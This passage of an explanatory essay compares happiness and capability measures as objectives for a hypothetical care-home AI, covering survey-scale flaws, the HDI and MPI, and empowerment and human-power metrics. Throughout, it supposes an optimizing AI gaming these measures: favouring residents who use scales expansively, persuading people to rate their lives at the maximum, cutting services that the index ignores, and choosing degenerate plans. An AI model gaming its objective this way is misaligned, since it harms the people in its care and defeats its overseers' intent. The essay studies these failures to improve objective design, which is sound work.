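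The economist Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert proposed measuring the range of a set instead, by treating options as points in space and measuring the region they span. If residents can have dinner at five or at eight, adding half past six doesn't change the range, because it lies between them, but adding three in the morning more than triples it. An AI that maximized range would therefore offer extremes, and might leave out the ordinary options that some people wanted.

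Foster shows how several of these rankings are connected. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, proposed a method that averages over possible tastes much as Kreps's does. Foster notes that if every logically possible taste is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to counting, because any option is as likely as any other to be Ruth's favourite and only the number of options matters. Counting therefore suits an AI that knows nothing about what people want. If only one taste is possible, the average becomes the value of the best option, so the best-option ranking suits an AI that knows exactly what they want.

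The owners want something between the two, and they can get it by deciding which tastes the AI has to provide for. Jones and Sugden suggest using the preferences that reasonable people might have in the person's position. The AI would then have to provide for a quiet Thursday, which some reasonable people want, but not for a fourth bingo room, which no reasonable person needs. If the owners set these tastes and their probabilities themselves, using answers from residents of other homes, the AI can't cut Ruth's options merely because it has learned to predict her choices.

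### A list or no list, a minimum or a maximum

All these rankings compare options that somebody has already selected and described. Nussbaum makes the selection herself. Ratti and Graves (2025) explain in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that she starts from the bare minimum that human dignity requires. On their reading, others may add to her list, but nobody can remove an item without violating that dignity.

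Sen has declined to draw up a definitive list and prefers to leave the selection to public discussion among the people concerned. But he does accept some selection. He contributed to the Human Development Index, which covers only health, education and income, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that basic capabilities are useful for "deciding on a cut-off point" when assessing poverty.

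If an AI's objective uses a fixed list of capabilities, the AI can't talk residents into dropping "affiliation" because visits are expensive to arrange. A fixed list also excludes capabilities that nobody should want to expand, such as Ratti and Graves's example of the capability to become a hitman. In the care home, one might be the ability to read other residents' letters, which would raise a simple count of capabilities. But the AI has no reason to protect what the list leaves out. The owners could follow Ratti and Graves's reading of Nussbaum and let residents add items but never remove them. A resident who cares about silence could then have it protected, and an AI that influenced the discussion could only add to its own duties.

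An AI told to maximize capability has to do more ranking than one told to secure a minimum. To maximize capability, it needs a score for every set it might bring about, and each score in the table has a flaw it could exploit. To secure a minimum, it only needs to establish whether each resident has at least one combination that meets every threshold, so it doesn't have to know whether three outings are better than four rooms of bingo.

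Somebody still has to set the thresholds. Ratti and Graves say it isn't clear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie, and London and Heidari don't assign numbers to θ. Once a person is above every threshold, London and Heidari judge further changes mainly by her own life plan. An AI told only to secure the minimum would have no reason to preserve Ruth's trips to the library, as long as some other activity brought her up to the threshold for senses, imagination and thought.

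The AI again has to rank capability sets when there isn't enough money to bring everyone up to the minimum. Suppose £3,000 would lift three residents who are just short of it, or bring a fourth, who is far below, halfway there. An AI that maximizes the number of people above the line will help the three. It could even take money from the fourth to do so, because she is below the line either way. The owners could tell it to put the worst off first, but it would then have to decide whether a resident in poor health is worse off than one with no friends. London and Heidari don't settle that question, but they hold that nobody may further impede the basic capabilities of a person who is already below the minimum, so the AI would at least have to leave the fourth resident what she has.

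## What development economics learned about measuring each

An AI responsible for people's welfare would have to work from data, and governments already collect a lot of it. They survey people about how satisfied they are with their lives, and they publish indices of health, schooling and living standards, which are the closest official statistics come to measuring capability. Economists have argued about the flaws in both kinds of measure for decades, mainly because a flawed number can mislead the people who read it. If an AI is trying to raise the number, exploiting a flaw may also be the easiest way to do it.

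### Averages of answers that only have an order

A woman who answers "very happy" is presumably happier than when she answered "pretty happy", but nobody knows by how much. Statisticians call such answers ordinal because they come in an order without known distances between them. An average requires those distances, and *The comparability of subjective scales* explains that without them it would be incoherent to call Finland the happiest country based on its average life satisfaction of 7.889 out of 10.

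In a hypothetical survey of two care homes, residents can answer "not too happy", scored 1, "pretty happy", scored 2, or "very happy", scored 3. In the northern home, everyone answers "pretty happy". In the southern home, 60% answer "very happy" and 40% answer "not too happy". The answers don't establish that "pretty happy" lies exactly halfway between the other two, so scoring it 2.5 is as legitimate as scoring it 2.

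| Labels for the three answers | Northern home | Southern home |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

An AI deciding which home's routine to copy would choose the southern home's if it used the first set of labels and the northern home's if it used the second.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that the problem is much more general. People who give the same answer may still differ in how they feel, so economists usually assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and estimate its average and spread from the answers. Unless the two groups have exactly the same spread, stretching the scale can reverse whichever ranking comes out. One such stretch replaces each person's happiness *h* with e^h, which widens the gaps at the top. A group with average μ and standard deviation σ then has a new average of

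e^(μ + σ²/2)

When the top of the happiness scale is stretched, the average of a group that started with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 rises to about 4.5. A group with a lower mean of 0.8 but a standard deviation of 1.5 rises to about 6.9, which reverses the ranking. If the happier group is also the more varied one, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead.

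Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research this way. Their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, lists these results, including the decline in American women's happiness and the effect of disability, which both matter to the debate about adaptation.

How worrying this is depends on how unevenly people space their answers. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Participants then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the eleven answers to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur score the unevenness from 0, where all the steps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale. The average was about 0.17 among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. More than a third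 of them said they had meant the steps to be equal, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5.

With three answers, this score is the difference between the two steps divided by the length of the whole scale. The label of 2.5 has a score of 0.5, which would be an extreme way to use the scale. But the ranking of the two homes reverses once the score passes 0.2, which is only just outside the plausible range. If 80% of the southern residents were very happy, the ranking would reverse only at a score above 0.6, and we could safely ignore that possibility.

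Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the regressions from 73 published papers on well-being. Some relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60% of the 28,522 estimates, but a plausible relabelling could reverse only about 25%. The statistically significant findings that supported the papers' conclusions almost never changed sign under a plausible relabelling. Bond and Lang are therefore right about what the answers alone can prove, but a well-supported claim that something makes people less satisfied will usually still hold.

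Estimates of trade-offs are much less secure. Using an American survey with 1.2 million answers, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed, for someone on the median income of $54,000. They got about $226,000 a year if the steps between points on the response scale are equal, and anything from $186,000 to $312,000 if the steps are uneven in plausible ways. An AI with a budget depends on such estimates because it needs to know how many jobs are worth as much as a new clinic, not only that unemployment is bad for people.

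### People who use the scale differently

Even if every step were equal, one person's 70 out of 100 might be another person's 80. To measure such differences, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, added calibration questions to a survey of 3,358 online workers. These have the same correct answer for everybody, such as how dark a circle on the screen is. Apart from errors, people's answers differed in two ways, which a simple equation can describe:

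report = shift + stretch × feeling

Someone with a high shift gives higher numbers for everything. Someone with a large stretch uses more of the scale, so the same change in feeling moves her answer further.

For some purposes, differences in how people use response scales matter little. When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for them, their results on which demographic groups were more satisfied with life barely changed, though several results about anxiety did change. Estimates of inequality changed most. After they removed both response errors and differences in scale use, the variation in well-being between people fell by more than half.

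An AI that maximizes the total of people's answers would favour people with a larger stretch. If a music lesson does Ruth and her neighbour Tom equal good, but Tom's stretch is twice as large, his answer might rise by 8 points and hers by 4, so the AI would give the lesson to Tom. It wouldn't need to know about stretch to do this, because it would learn from the ratings that helping Tom raises the total more.

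Comparing each resident only with herself removes the part of her shift that stays constant. But Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation in shift persisted over about seven weeks, compared with nearly 90% of the variation in stretch. The owners could repeat the calibration questions to check whether a resident's scale had moved. If Ruth rates the same circle darker in June than in January, a rise in her happiness answers over those months may mean little. This check would detect a general drift towards higher numbers, but not an AI that coached her only on the happiness question.

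Rounding gives an AI another way to raise the score without helping people much. According to Barrington-Leigh (2024), many people use only a few focal numbers on the life satisfaction scale, and education predicts who does so. As a result, earlier studies underestimated how much income matters and found puzzlingly small or even negative benefits from education. Suppose a resident answers only 0, 5 or 10, whichever is nearest. A small kindness that lifts her from 7.4 to 7.6 adds five points to the score, while a much greater one that lifts her from 3 to 7 adds nothing. An AI that experimented with small kindnesses would soon discover which residents' scores they could raise by five points.

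### Putting a price on a point of satisfaction

Britain already uses life satisfaction to appraise public spending. The unit is the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. In 2021 the Treasury issued guidance on well-being to supplement its Green Book, the manual officials use to compare projects. The guidance valued a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a lift for the minibus raised the satisfaction of 30 residents by half a point for two years, it would produce 30 WELLBYs, worth £390,000.

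This lets officials compare a bus service with a mental health clinic in one unit, and anyone can check their arithmetic. But the price in pounds depends partly on how much satisfaction people get from income, which is one side of the trade-off that Kaiser and Lepinteur found to be very sensitive to uneven steps. The price also gives odd results where satisfaction responds weakly to hardship. In the German survey, falling into poverty lowered satisfaction by 0.2 to 0.3 points, so keeping someone out of poverty for a year would be worth only £2,600 to £3,900.

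Adding up WELLBYs also gives tiny effects on many people a large total value. If a policy raises the average satisfaction of 67 million people by 0.001 points for a year, it produces 67,000 WELLBYs, worth £871 million. No ordinary survey could reliably detect so small a change, and changing the question that comes before the one about satisfaction could easily shift the answers by more. A civil servant would probably distrust that figure, but an AI that maximized WELLBYs would have reason to look for more such policies.

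A defender of the WELLBY could say that these are defects in the measurement and that satisfaction is still what matters. The philosopher Michael Plant disputes that in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*. He considers the theory that a person's welfare simply is her own judgement of how her life is going. The theory is appealing because nobody else can overrule her, but Plant argues that it has two unacceptable implications.

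Plant calls one of them automaximisation. If my judgement settles how well my life is going, I can make it go as well as possible by deciding that it does. Plant says he has done this himself, since it has no downside. He adds that anyone who believes the theory should be excited about persuading people to rate their present lives at the maximum, because this would be quicker than making them richer or healthier. Such a campaign would be an obvious plan for an AI that maximizes WELLBYs, and if the theory is true, it would really improve people's lives.

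The philosopher L. W. Sumner, the theory's best-known defender, requires the judgement to be informed and free from manipulation. Plant replies that a well-informed person can still freely decide to call her life perfect for a silly reason. This objection to the theory seems right. Sumner's condition would be more useful in an instruction to an AI, where the main worry is that the AI will manipulate people, rather than that people will freely decide to think well of their lives.

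Plant's other objection is that, on this theory, too few beings would have any welfare. Dogs and some people with cognitive disabilities can suffer, but they presumably can't judge their lives as a whole, so nothing could make their lives go better or worse for them. In the care home, this would apply to residents with advanced dementia. An AI that maximized life satisfaction could turn off the heating in their rooms without lowering its score.

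Plant leans towards hedonism as a theory of welfare, but he still thinks life satisfaction surveys are worthwhile. A life satisfaction question takes 30 seconds or less to answer, while reconstructing in detail how someone felt the previous day takes about 40 minutes. The question also lets people apply their own standards, and a life that seems good on one theory of welfare usually seems good on the others. This last reason assumes that people are trying to report honestly how their lives are going, and an AI under pressure to raise the answers could change that.

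### What people do and what they could do

A capability index avoids the problems with happiness scales, but most of the data behind it describe functionings, which are what people actually do and are, rather than what they could do or be. An interviewer who weighed Sen's fasting person and his starving person and asked what they ate yesterday couldn't tell them apart, although only the fasting person could have eaten.

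In ordinary conditions, measuring what people do instead of what they are able to do is often harmless. Very few people go hungry by choice, so the number of hungry people is a good estimate of the number who can't get food. But the estimate becomes unreliable if someone starts forcing people to eat. An AI scored on meals eaten could force-feed a person who is fasting by choice, which would improve the hunger figures but take away her option to fast.

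Some official statistics come closer to recording people's options. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the United Nations Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, recommends tracking the share of rural people who live within 2 kilometres of an all-season road. This figure includes everyone who lives that close, whether or not they use the road. But Ruth can't walk 2 kilometres, so if she lived that far from a road in the countryside, the figure would count her as having access even though she couldn't reach it.

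Researchers could also ask people what they are able to do, but this relies on self-reports again, and people may misjudge what is open to them. Researchers could compare groups instead. If none of 200 wheelchair users in a town ever takes the bus, it is hard to believe that all of them prefer to stay at home. In the care home, the owners could test the option directly. Each month they could pick ten residents at random, ask who would like to go out that afternoon, and check whether those who say yes get out. The AI would then have to provide real transport, as long as it can't influence who says yes.

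### The Human Development Index

The best-known index inspired by Sen's ideas is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income. Each component is a country's position between a fixed lowest and highest value, so that 0 is the bottom and 1 the top. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) gives these figures for Costa Rica:

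| Component | Costa Rica | Lowest and highest values | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 80.8 years | 20 and 85 | 0.935 |
| Expected schooling for a child starting now | 16.3 years | 0 and 18 | 0.906 |
| Average schooling of adults | 8.8 years | 0 and 15 | 0.587 |
| National income per person | $23,417 | $100 and $75,000 | 0.824 |

The formula uses the logarithm of income, because an extra $1,000 makes more difference to a poor country than to a rich one. The two schooling figures average 0.746, and the HDI is the cube root of the three components multiplied together:

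HDI = (0.935 × 0.746 × 0.824)^(1/3) ≈ 0.83

UNDP's own figure, from unrounded data, is 0.833.

An optimizer would quickly find the index's weak points. Expected schooling depends on enrolment, so a government can raise it by keeping children on the register without teaching them anything. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP prefers the share of young people who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics, which is harder to fake. Income is measured as a national average, so an extra million dollars for the richest person in Costa Rica counts as much as the same sum divided among the poorest. The index also doesn't measure what people are free to do, so a dictatorship can score as well as a democracy.

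The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the HDI's weights set a price on human life that its designers never stated, and that this price is far lower in poor countries. The price is the amount of income per person a country could give up for one more year of life expectancy without lowering its HDI. It is about $2,000 a year for Costa Rica, but about $62 for an imaginary country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 55. An AI that maximized the poorer country's HDI would therefore reject a vaccination programme that cost $100 per person per year and added a year to the average life.

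In defence of the formula, the two prices are similar as shares of income: $62 is 6% of the poorer country's and $2,000 is about 8% of Costa Rica's. People with very little money also have urgent uses for it. But the prices follow from giving three components equal weight, which the expert group calls transparent but "essentially arbitrary", and not from thinking about how people in either country would make the trade. A badly chosen price might move a country a few places in an annual ranking, whereas an AI would use it to decide which clinics to close.

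The index also moves very slowly, which makes small errors more tempting. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* now projects that the world will reach UNDP's "very high" category around 2060 instead of 2030. For Costa Rica, a rise of 0.001 takes about 2% more income or less than three months of extra life expectancy. Accounting changes can raise measured income by much more than 2%. In 2014 Nigeria revised its gross domestic product (GDP) up by 89% by updating its calculation method, which didn't change people's actual incomes.

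### Three households and a poverty line

National averages can hide the fact that the same families lack food, schooling and clean water at once. The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) was designed to show this overlap. It uses a method that Sabina Alkire developed with James Foster, who also studied rankings of freedom. The global version checks each household for ten deprivations. Four count for 3 points each: an undernourished member, the death of a child, no member with six years of schooling, and a child out of school. The other six count for 1 point each: inadequate cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and basic possessions. Everyone in a household with at least 6 of the 18 possible points counts as poor.

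Imagine a village of three households with five people each:

- **Household A** has an undernourished member and lacks clean cooking fuel, sanitation and decent housing, for 6 points. It is poor, but only just.
- **Household B** has all four of the major deprivations and lacks clean cooking fuel and electricity, for 14 points. It is very poor.
- **Household C** lacks clean cooking fuel, sanitation and decent housing, for 3 points. It is not poor.

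The index multiplies the share of people who are poor, H, by the average share of the 18 points that poor people have, A:

MPI = H × A

Two of the three households are poor, so H is 66.7%. The poor households average 10 points out of 18, so A is 55.6%, and the MPI is 0.370. An AI with enough money for one clean stove has to decide which household gets it.

| What the AI does | Share who are poor | Average deprivation of the poor | MPI |
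|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7% | 55.6% | 0.370 |
| Gives the stove to household A | 33.3% | 77.8% | 0.259 |
| Gives the stove to household B | 66.7% | 52.8% | 0.352 |
| Gives the stove to household C | 66.7% | 55.6% | 0.370 |
| Cuts off C's electricity and clean water | 66.7% | 55.6% | 0.370 |

The stove removes one point of deprivation from whichever household receives it. Giving it to household A lowers the index six times as much as giving it to household B, because A drops below the line and its five remaining points stop counting, even though A still has an undernourished member and no toilet. The last row shows a worse problem, since the AI can take two basic services away from household C, perhaps to save money for more stoves, without changing the index.

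Alkire and Foster's method is still better than a plain count of poor people, which a stove for household B would not change. The line also lets statisticians concentrate on people with several serious problems. Without it, almost everyone in a poor country might count as poor. But an AI's objective doesn't have to label anyone as poor. If the AI's owners removed the line and counted every point, the stove would be worth the same in all three households, and cutting off C's water would raise the poverty index.

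This would still leave the cut-offs for each deprivation. A household doesn't count as deprived in schooling if one member has completed six years, so an AI could educate one child in each family and ignore the rest. It could get the same result without teaching anyone by persuading an educated relative to move in. Once one member is undernourished, the index also stays the same if that person gets hungrier or another member becomes undernourished.

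These are reasons not to maximize the index, but they don't make what it shows today less trustworthy. Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) reports that more people are now poor by this measure, the first increase in a record that goes back to 2010. It would be wrong to dismiss that increase because a hypothetical AI could have hidden it by handing out stoves.

### Official indicators under pressure

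Even without AI, people manipulate official statistics. The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments competed to rise in the ranking. The Bank cancelled the series in 2021 after investigators from a law firm reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior managers. The changes moved China from 85th place to 78th, and outsiders could not have detected them from the published ranking.

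People can game a cut-off without breaking any rules. The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied Chicago schools after the authorities began to judge them by the share of pupils who passed a test. Scores rose for pupils in the middle, many of whom were near the pass mark, but the economists found no gains for the weakest. Teachers could see which children were within reach of passing, and an AI in charge of a country's poverty programme would know how close every household was to the poverty line.

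The United Nations is trying to agree on measures of progress to complement GDP. In May 2026, its High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed 31 indicators that cover both happiness and capabilities. They include life satisfaction, loneliness, healthy life expectancy, safe drinking water and the Multidimensional Poverty Index. The group adds that some violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, can't meaningfully be reduced to metrics.

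The experts couldn't agree on a single headline number. They describe one option that adjusts household income for inequality, and another that also lowers the result when health or the environment falls short of a benchmark. The weights for the broader option are hard to choose. One method they discuss is to weight each component by its estimated effect on life satisfaction. An index of health, income and clean air would then still depend on a happiness survey. The weights would depend on the relative sizes of the effects, which can change a great deal with plausible differences in the spacing between survey answers.

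Governments are divided on the same point. According to the United Nations (2026), some want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index. More than 160 submissions informed a paper sent to member states in September 2026. Talks led by Spain and Malaysia resumed on November 10 to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data.

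A list without a headline number suits people better than it suits an AI. A minister can see from 31 figures that loneliness is rising while incomes grow, and argue about it in parliament. An AI choosing between two budgets needs some way to weigh loneliness against income, and if nobody supplies one, it will have to use its own. Figures for several of the indicators also take an average of two to four years to appear, so a fast system could exploit a flaw for that long before anyone saw the results.

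### Which errors an optimizer would find

Some errors, such as a resident slipping while moving the slider or being cross because it's raining, hardly affect the average when there are enough residents and evenings. They can still mislead an AI that tests many activities at once. If it tests 100 activities that have no effect on anyone, and its estimate of each effect is typically off by 0.1 points, the best of them will appear to raise satisfaction by about 0.25 points through luck alone. The owners can correct this by testing that activity again on other residents, since the luck won't repeat.

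Measuring again doesn't remove the errors that reward favouring Tom or giving household A a stove. Tom's answers will respond strongly next time too, and household A will still be closest to the line. A larger sample would only help the AI find such cases more precisely. An error is therefore dangerous when an AI optimises the measure if the error persists across repeated measurements and depends on something the AI can choose, such as whom to help, how to word a question or which deprivation to remove.

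By this test, both kinds of measure have errors that an AI would exploit, but those in the HDI and the MPI are easier to find first because they lie mostly in published formulas. An analyst can calculate in an afternoon that a year of life is valued at $62 or that one stove is worth six, and can change the formula before an AI uses it. The flaws in happiness scores are harder to find because they lie in how millions of people privately use a scale, and researchers needed specially designed surveys to estimate even the averages. The gap between functionings and options is also harder to repair than a formula, because no published data show how many of the people who stayed at home could have gone out.

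## Objectives that reward an AI for widening human options

An AI with a good model of the care home could estimate whether Ruth can go out by predicting where she would end up if she tried. Researchers have used this idea to design several objectives that reward an AI for increasing what people can bring about, regardless of how happy they are.

### Influence measured in bits

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined the oldest of these measures. They were looking for a goal that would suit any animal or robot, and noticed that many useful things bring more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, and money does something similar for a person. Counting the available actions would be too crude, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. So they treat an action as a message, and calculate how much its result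 reveals about it:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards. I is their mutual information, the average number of bits one learns about A by observing S. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, including at random, so empowerment measures how much influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it.

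Suppose Ruth's room has two doors, one to the garden and one to the lounge. Anyone who finds her in the garden knows which door she chose, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If both doors lead to the same corridor, no one can tell from her position which door she chose, and she has 0 bits. If the doors lead to the garden and the lounge but her powered wheelchair takes the wrong door one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits. Four doors to four different places would give her 2 bits.

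Two doors to two broom cupboards would also give her 1 bit, as long as she can tell the cupboards apart. Klyubin and colleagues accept this. They describe a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce and see its own flash of light. Maximizing empowerment would preserve both its eyes and its flash, even if the flash is useless.

### From robots to coding assistants

Researchers later began to reward machines for somebody else's empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces this work. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules of thumb, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's reward, estimating it from the variety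 of states a person could reach. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues found a way to estimate a person's influence in larger environments, so that an assistant could help without inferring what the person wanted. Most of these assistants worked in grids or simple video games.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then spend time fixing the part the assistant guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

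They train the assistant on finished programs. They cut each program at a random point and have a language model estimate the probability of each remaining token (a word or fragment of code). The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 93% and 60%. The first three have a combined probability of 87%, but the fourth would lower it to 52%. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

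The method relates to empowerment because a predictable keystroke carries little information about how the program will turn out. A token can't carry more information about the future than its own unpredictability, so the assistant takes over typing that gives the programmer little influence. But unpredictable typing can also give her little influence. For example, nobody can predict what she will call a variable, yet the name doesn't change what the program does. The method also doesn't measure whether she has more options afterwards.

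Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with a language model playing the programmer, which accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added its own code. They trained on 4,138 programming problems, with solutions written by the same model that played the programmer. They compared these assistants with untrained ones, some of which had to stop after 10 or 20 tokens, and with assistants trained to copy the next 10, the next 20 or a random number of tokens. The table gives the share of 554 new problems that each pair of assistant and programmer solved.

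| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Trained with the empowerment method | Best reported alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method came first in every row, though the gap in the fifth is small enough to be chance. In the fourth row, the simulated programmer accepted only 32% of the trained assistant's suggestions. It accepted 54% of those from an untrained assistant that stopped after 10 tokens, but solved only 16% of the problems with its help. A developer who rewarded acceptance, which is a form of approval, would have chosen the worse assistant.

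Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained with the method, and the other was untrained and limited to 20 tokens. Each person worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. They later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion from the trained assistant, compared with 12.9 for the other. The trained assistant was favoured on relevance by 61% of participants, a result that could easily be due to chance.

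The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Participants may simply have preferred fewer, shorter interruptions, and the study can't separate that from any benefit of stopping at the right moment. It also measures what people liked and kept, not how much control they had over their programs.

Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowering conversations with Claude, also want assistants that support human empowerment. But in everyday life, predictable choices are often important. Ruth has lunch with her sister every Tuesday and has voted for the same party for fifty years, so an assistant that took over every choice it could predict would book the lunch and fill in her ballot.

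### Useless influence

A further problem is that maximizing a person's empowerment can keep her from reaching her goals, even if the AI calculates empowerment exactly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine an AI that can connect a person's controls either to four goals or to a board of seven useless switches. She has three moves. With the switches, she can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each move, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, she can reach any one of the four at any of the three moves, or reach none of them, so there are 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximizes her empowerment therefore gives her the switches, and she can't reach any of her goals.

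Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the controls do what Ruth intends. If the AI swaps the labels on the buttons for her two doors, her empowerment stays at 1 bit, but until she discovers the swap, she will end up in the lounge when she wants the garden.

### From one goal to everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham designed their human power metric to measure whether people can get what they might want. It starts with a set of possible goals. Each goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Ruth is in the garden. The AI doesn't guess which goal she has. For each one it uses a model of how she would behave if she had that goal, including the mistakes she would make, and works out her capability C of reaching it:

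C = 1 if she has already reached the goal

C = γ × (expected C one step later) if she hasn't

If everything ends before she reaches her goal, C is 0. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so C is her chance of success, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in three steps has a C of about 0.97.

The second equation combines her goals into her individual power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

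The sum runs over all possible goals. A goal she has already reached adds 1 to the sum, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits if she can reach nothing else. Leaving out such goals and ignoring delay, four goals she is certain to reach if she tries give her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Eight goals at even odds give her only 1 bit when ζ is 2, because each adds 0.5² = 0.25 and the sum is 2. The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. If it were 1, the eight uncertain goals would be worth as much as the four certain ones.

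Heitzig and Potham derive this equation from seven axioms, including one that adding an unreachable goal doesn't change the result and another that power over independent parts of life adds up. If Ruth can choose between four dinners (2 bits) and, separately, between eight outings (3 bits), she has 32 combinations, or 5 bits. The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but don't set its exact value. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Full control over four outcomes is then worth 2 bits, and a lottery she can't influence between the same four outcomes is worth −2 bits.

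An AI that empowers one person may disempower somebody else, as Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found in between 27% and 96% of their simulated environments. The third equation therefore combines the power of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum now runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose Ruth and Tom have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the AI takes away Ruth's last choice, her term rises from ½ to 1. However much power it then gives Tom, the sum stays above 1 and P stays below 0, so the AI can't justify the exchange.

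Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that no gains to *k* other people who start with 1 bit each can offset the loss of one person's last bit, as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this protects Ruth against gains to only one other person. If taking her last choice lets two neighbours each go from two goals they can reach with certainty to more than four, the AI scores higher by taking it.

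To protect each of the 100 residents against the other 99, the owners would have to set ξ to about 6.7. But the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful. Adding a tenth of a bit for a resident who has 0 bits would outweigh any increase for 30 residents who have 1 bit each.

The fourth equation extends the score over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

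Pₜ is everyone's combined power at time *t*, and the discount γᵣ makes later moments count for less. A positive η makes the AI prefer steady power, and a positive ρ makes it dislike uncertainty. Suppose η and ρ are both 1 and there is no discount. One bit of power today and one tomorrow score 0, while none today and two tomorrow score −0.32. For a single moment, a coin toss between 0 bits and 2 bits is worth 0.68 bits, less than its average of 1.

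The fifth equation determines how the AI acts. It doesn't always choose the action with the highest score. If Q is the long-term power it expects after an action, in bits, then

probability of the action ∝ 2^(βQ)

When β is 1, the AI is twice as likely to choose an action that scores one bit more than another, and when β is 5, it is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham do not have the AI maximize fully because their metric almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a full maximizer might drive those to terrible levels. Maximizing imperfectly helps when the difference in score is small, but very little when it is extreme. If β is 5 and a degenerate plan scores ten bits more than a sensible one, the AI is about a quadrillion times as likely to choose the degenerate plan.

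Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high human power on this metric guarantees some empowerment. If a person can reliably reach whichever of several mutually exclusive goals she has, her actions must have at least a certain amount of influence. The converse doesn't hold, as the useless switches show. In 1,000 random environments without such traps, empowerment and the minimum empowerment that human power guarantees ranked situations only roughly alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. They don't claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

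### Menus, confirmations and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about how an AI with this objective would behave in toy models, each of which contains only one person. One concerns how many options it would offer. They assume that a person sometimes picks the wrong item, and does so more often from a longer menu. If her rationality is β_h, she gets the item she wants from a menu of *k* with probability

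e^(β_h) / (e^(β_h) + k − 1)

The AI gives the human the most power by offering her about (e^(β_h) − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β_h is her rationality and ζ is the reliability preference. If β_h is 3 and ζ is 2, that is about 19 options.

| Options on the menu | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits |

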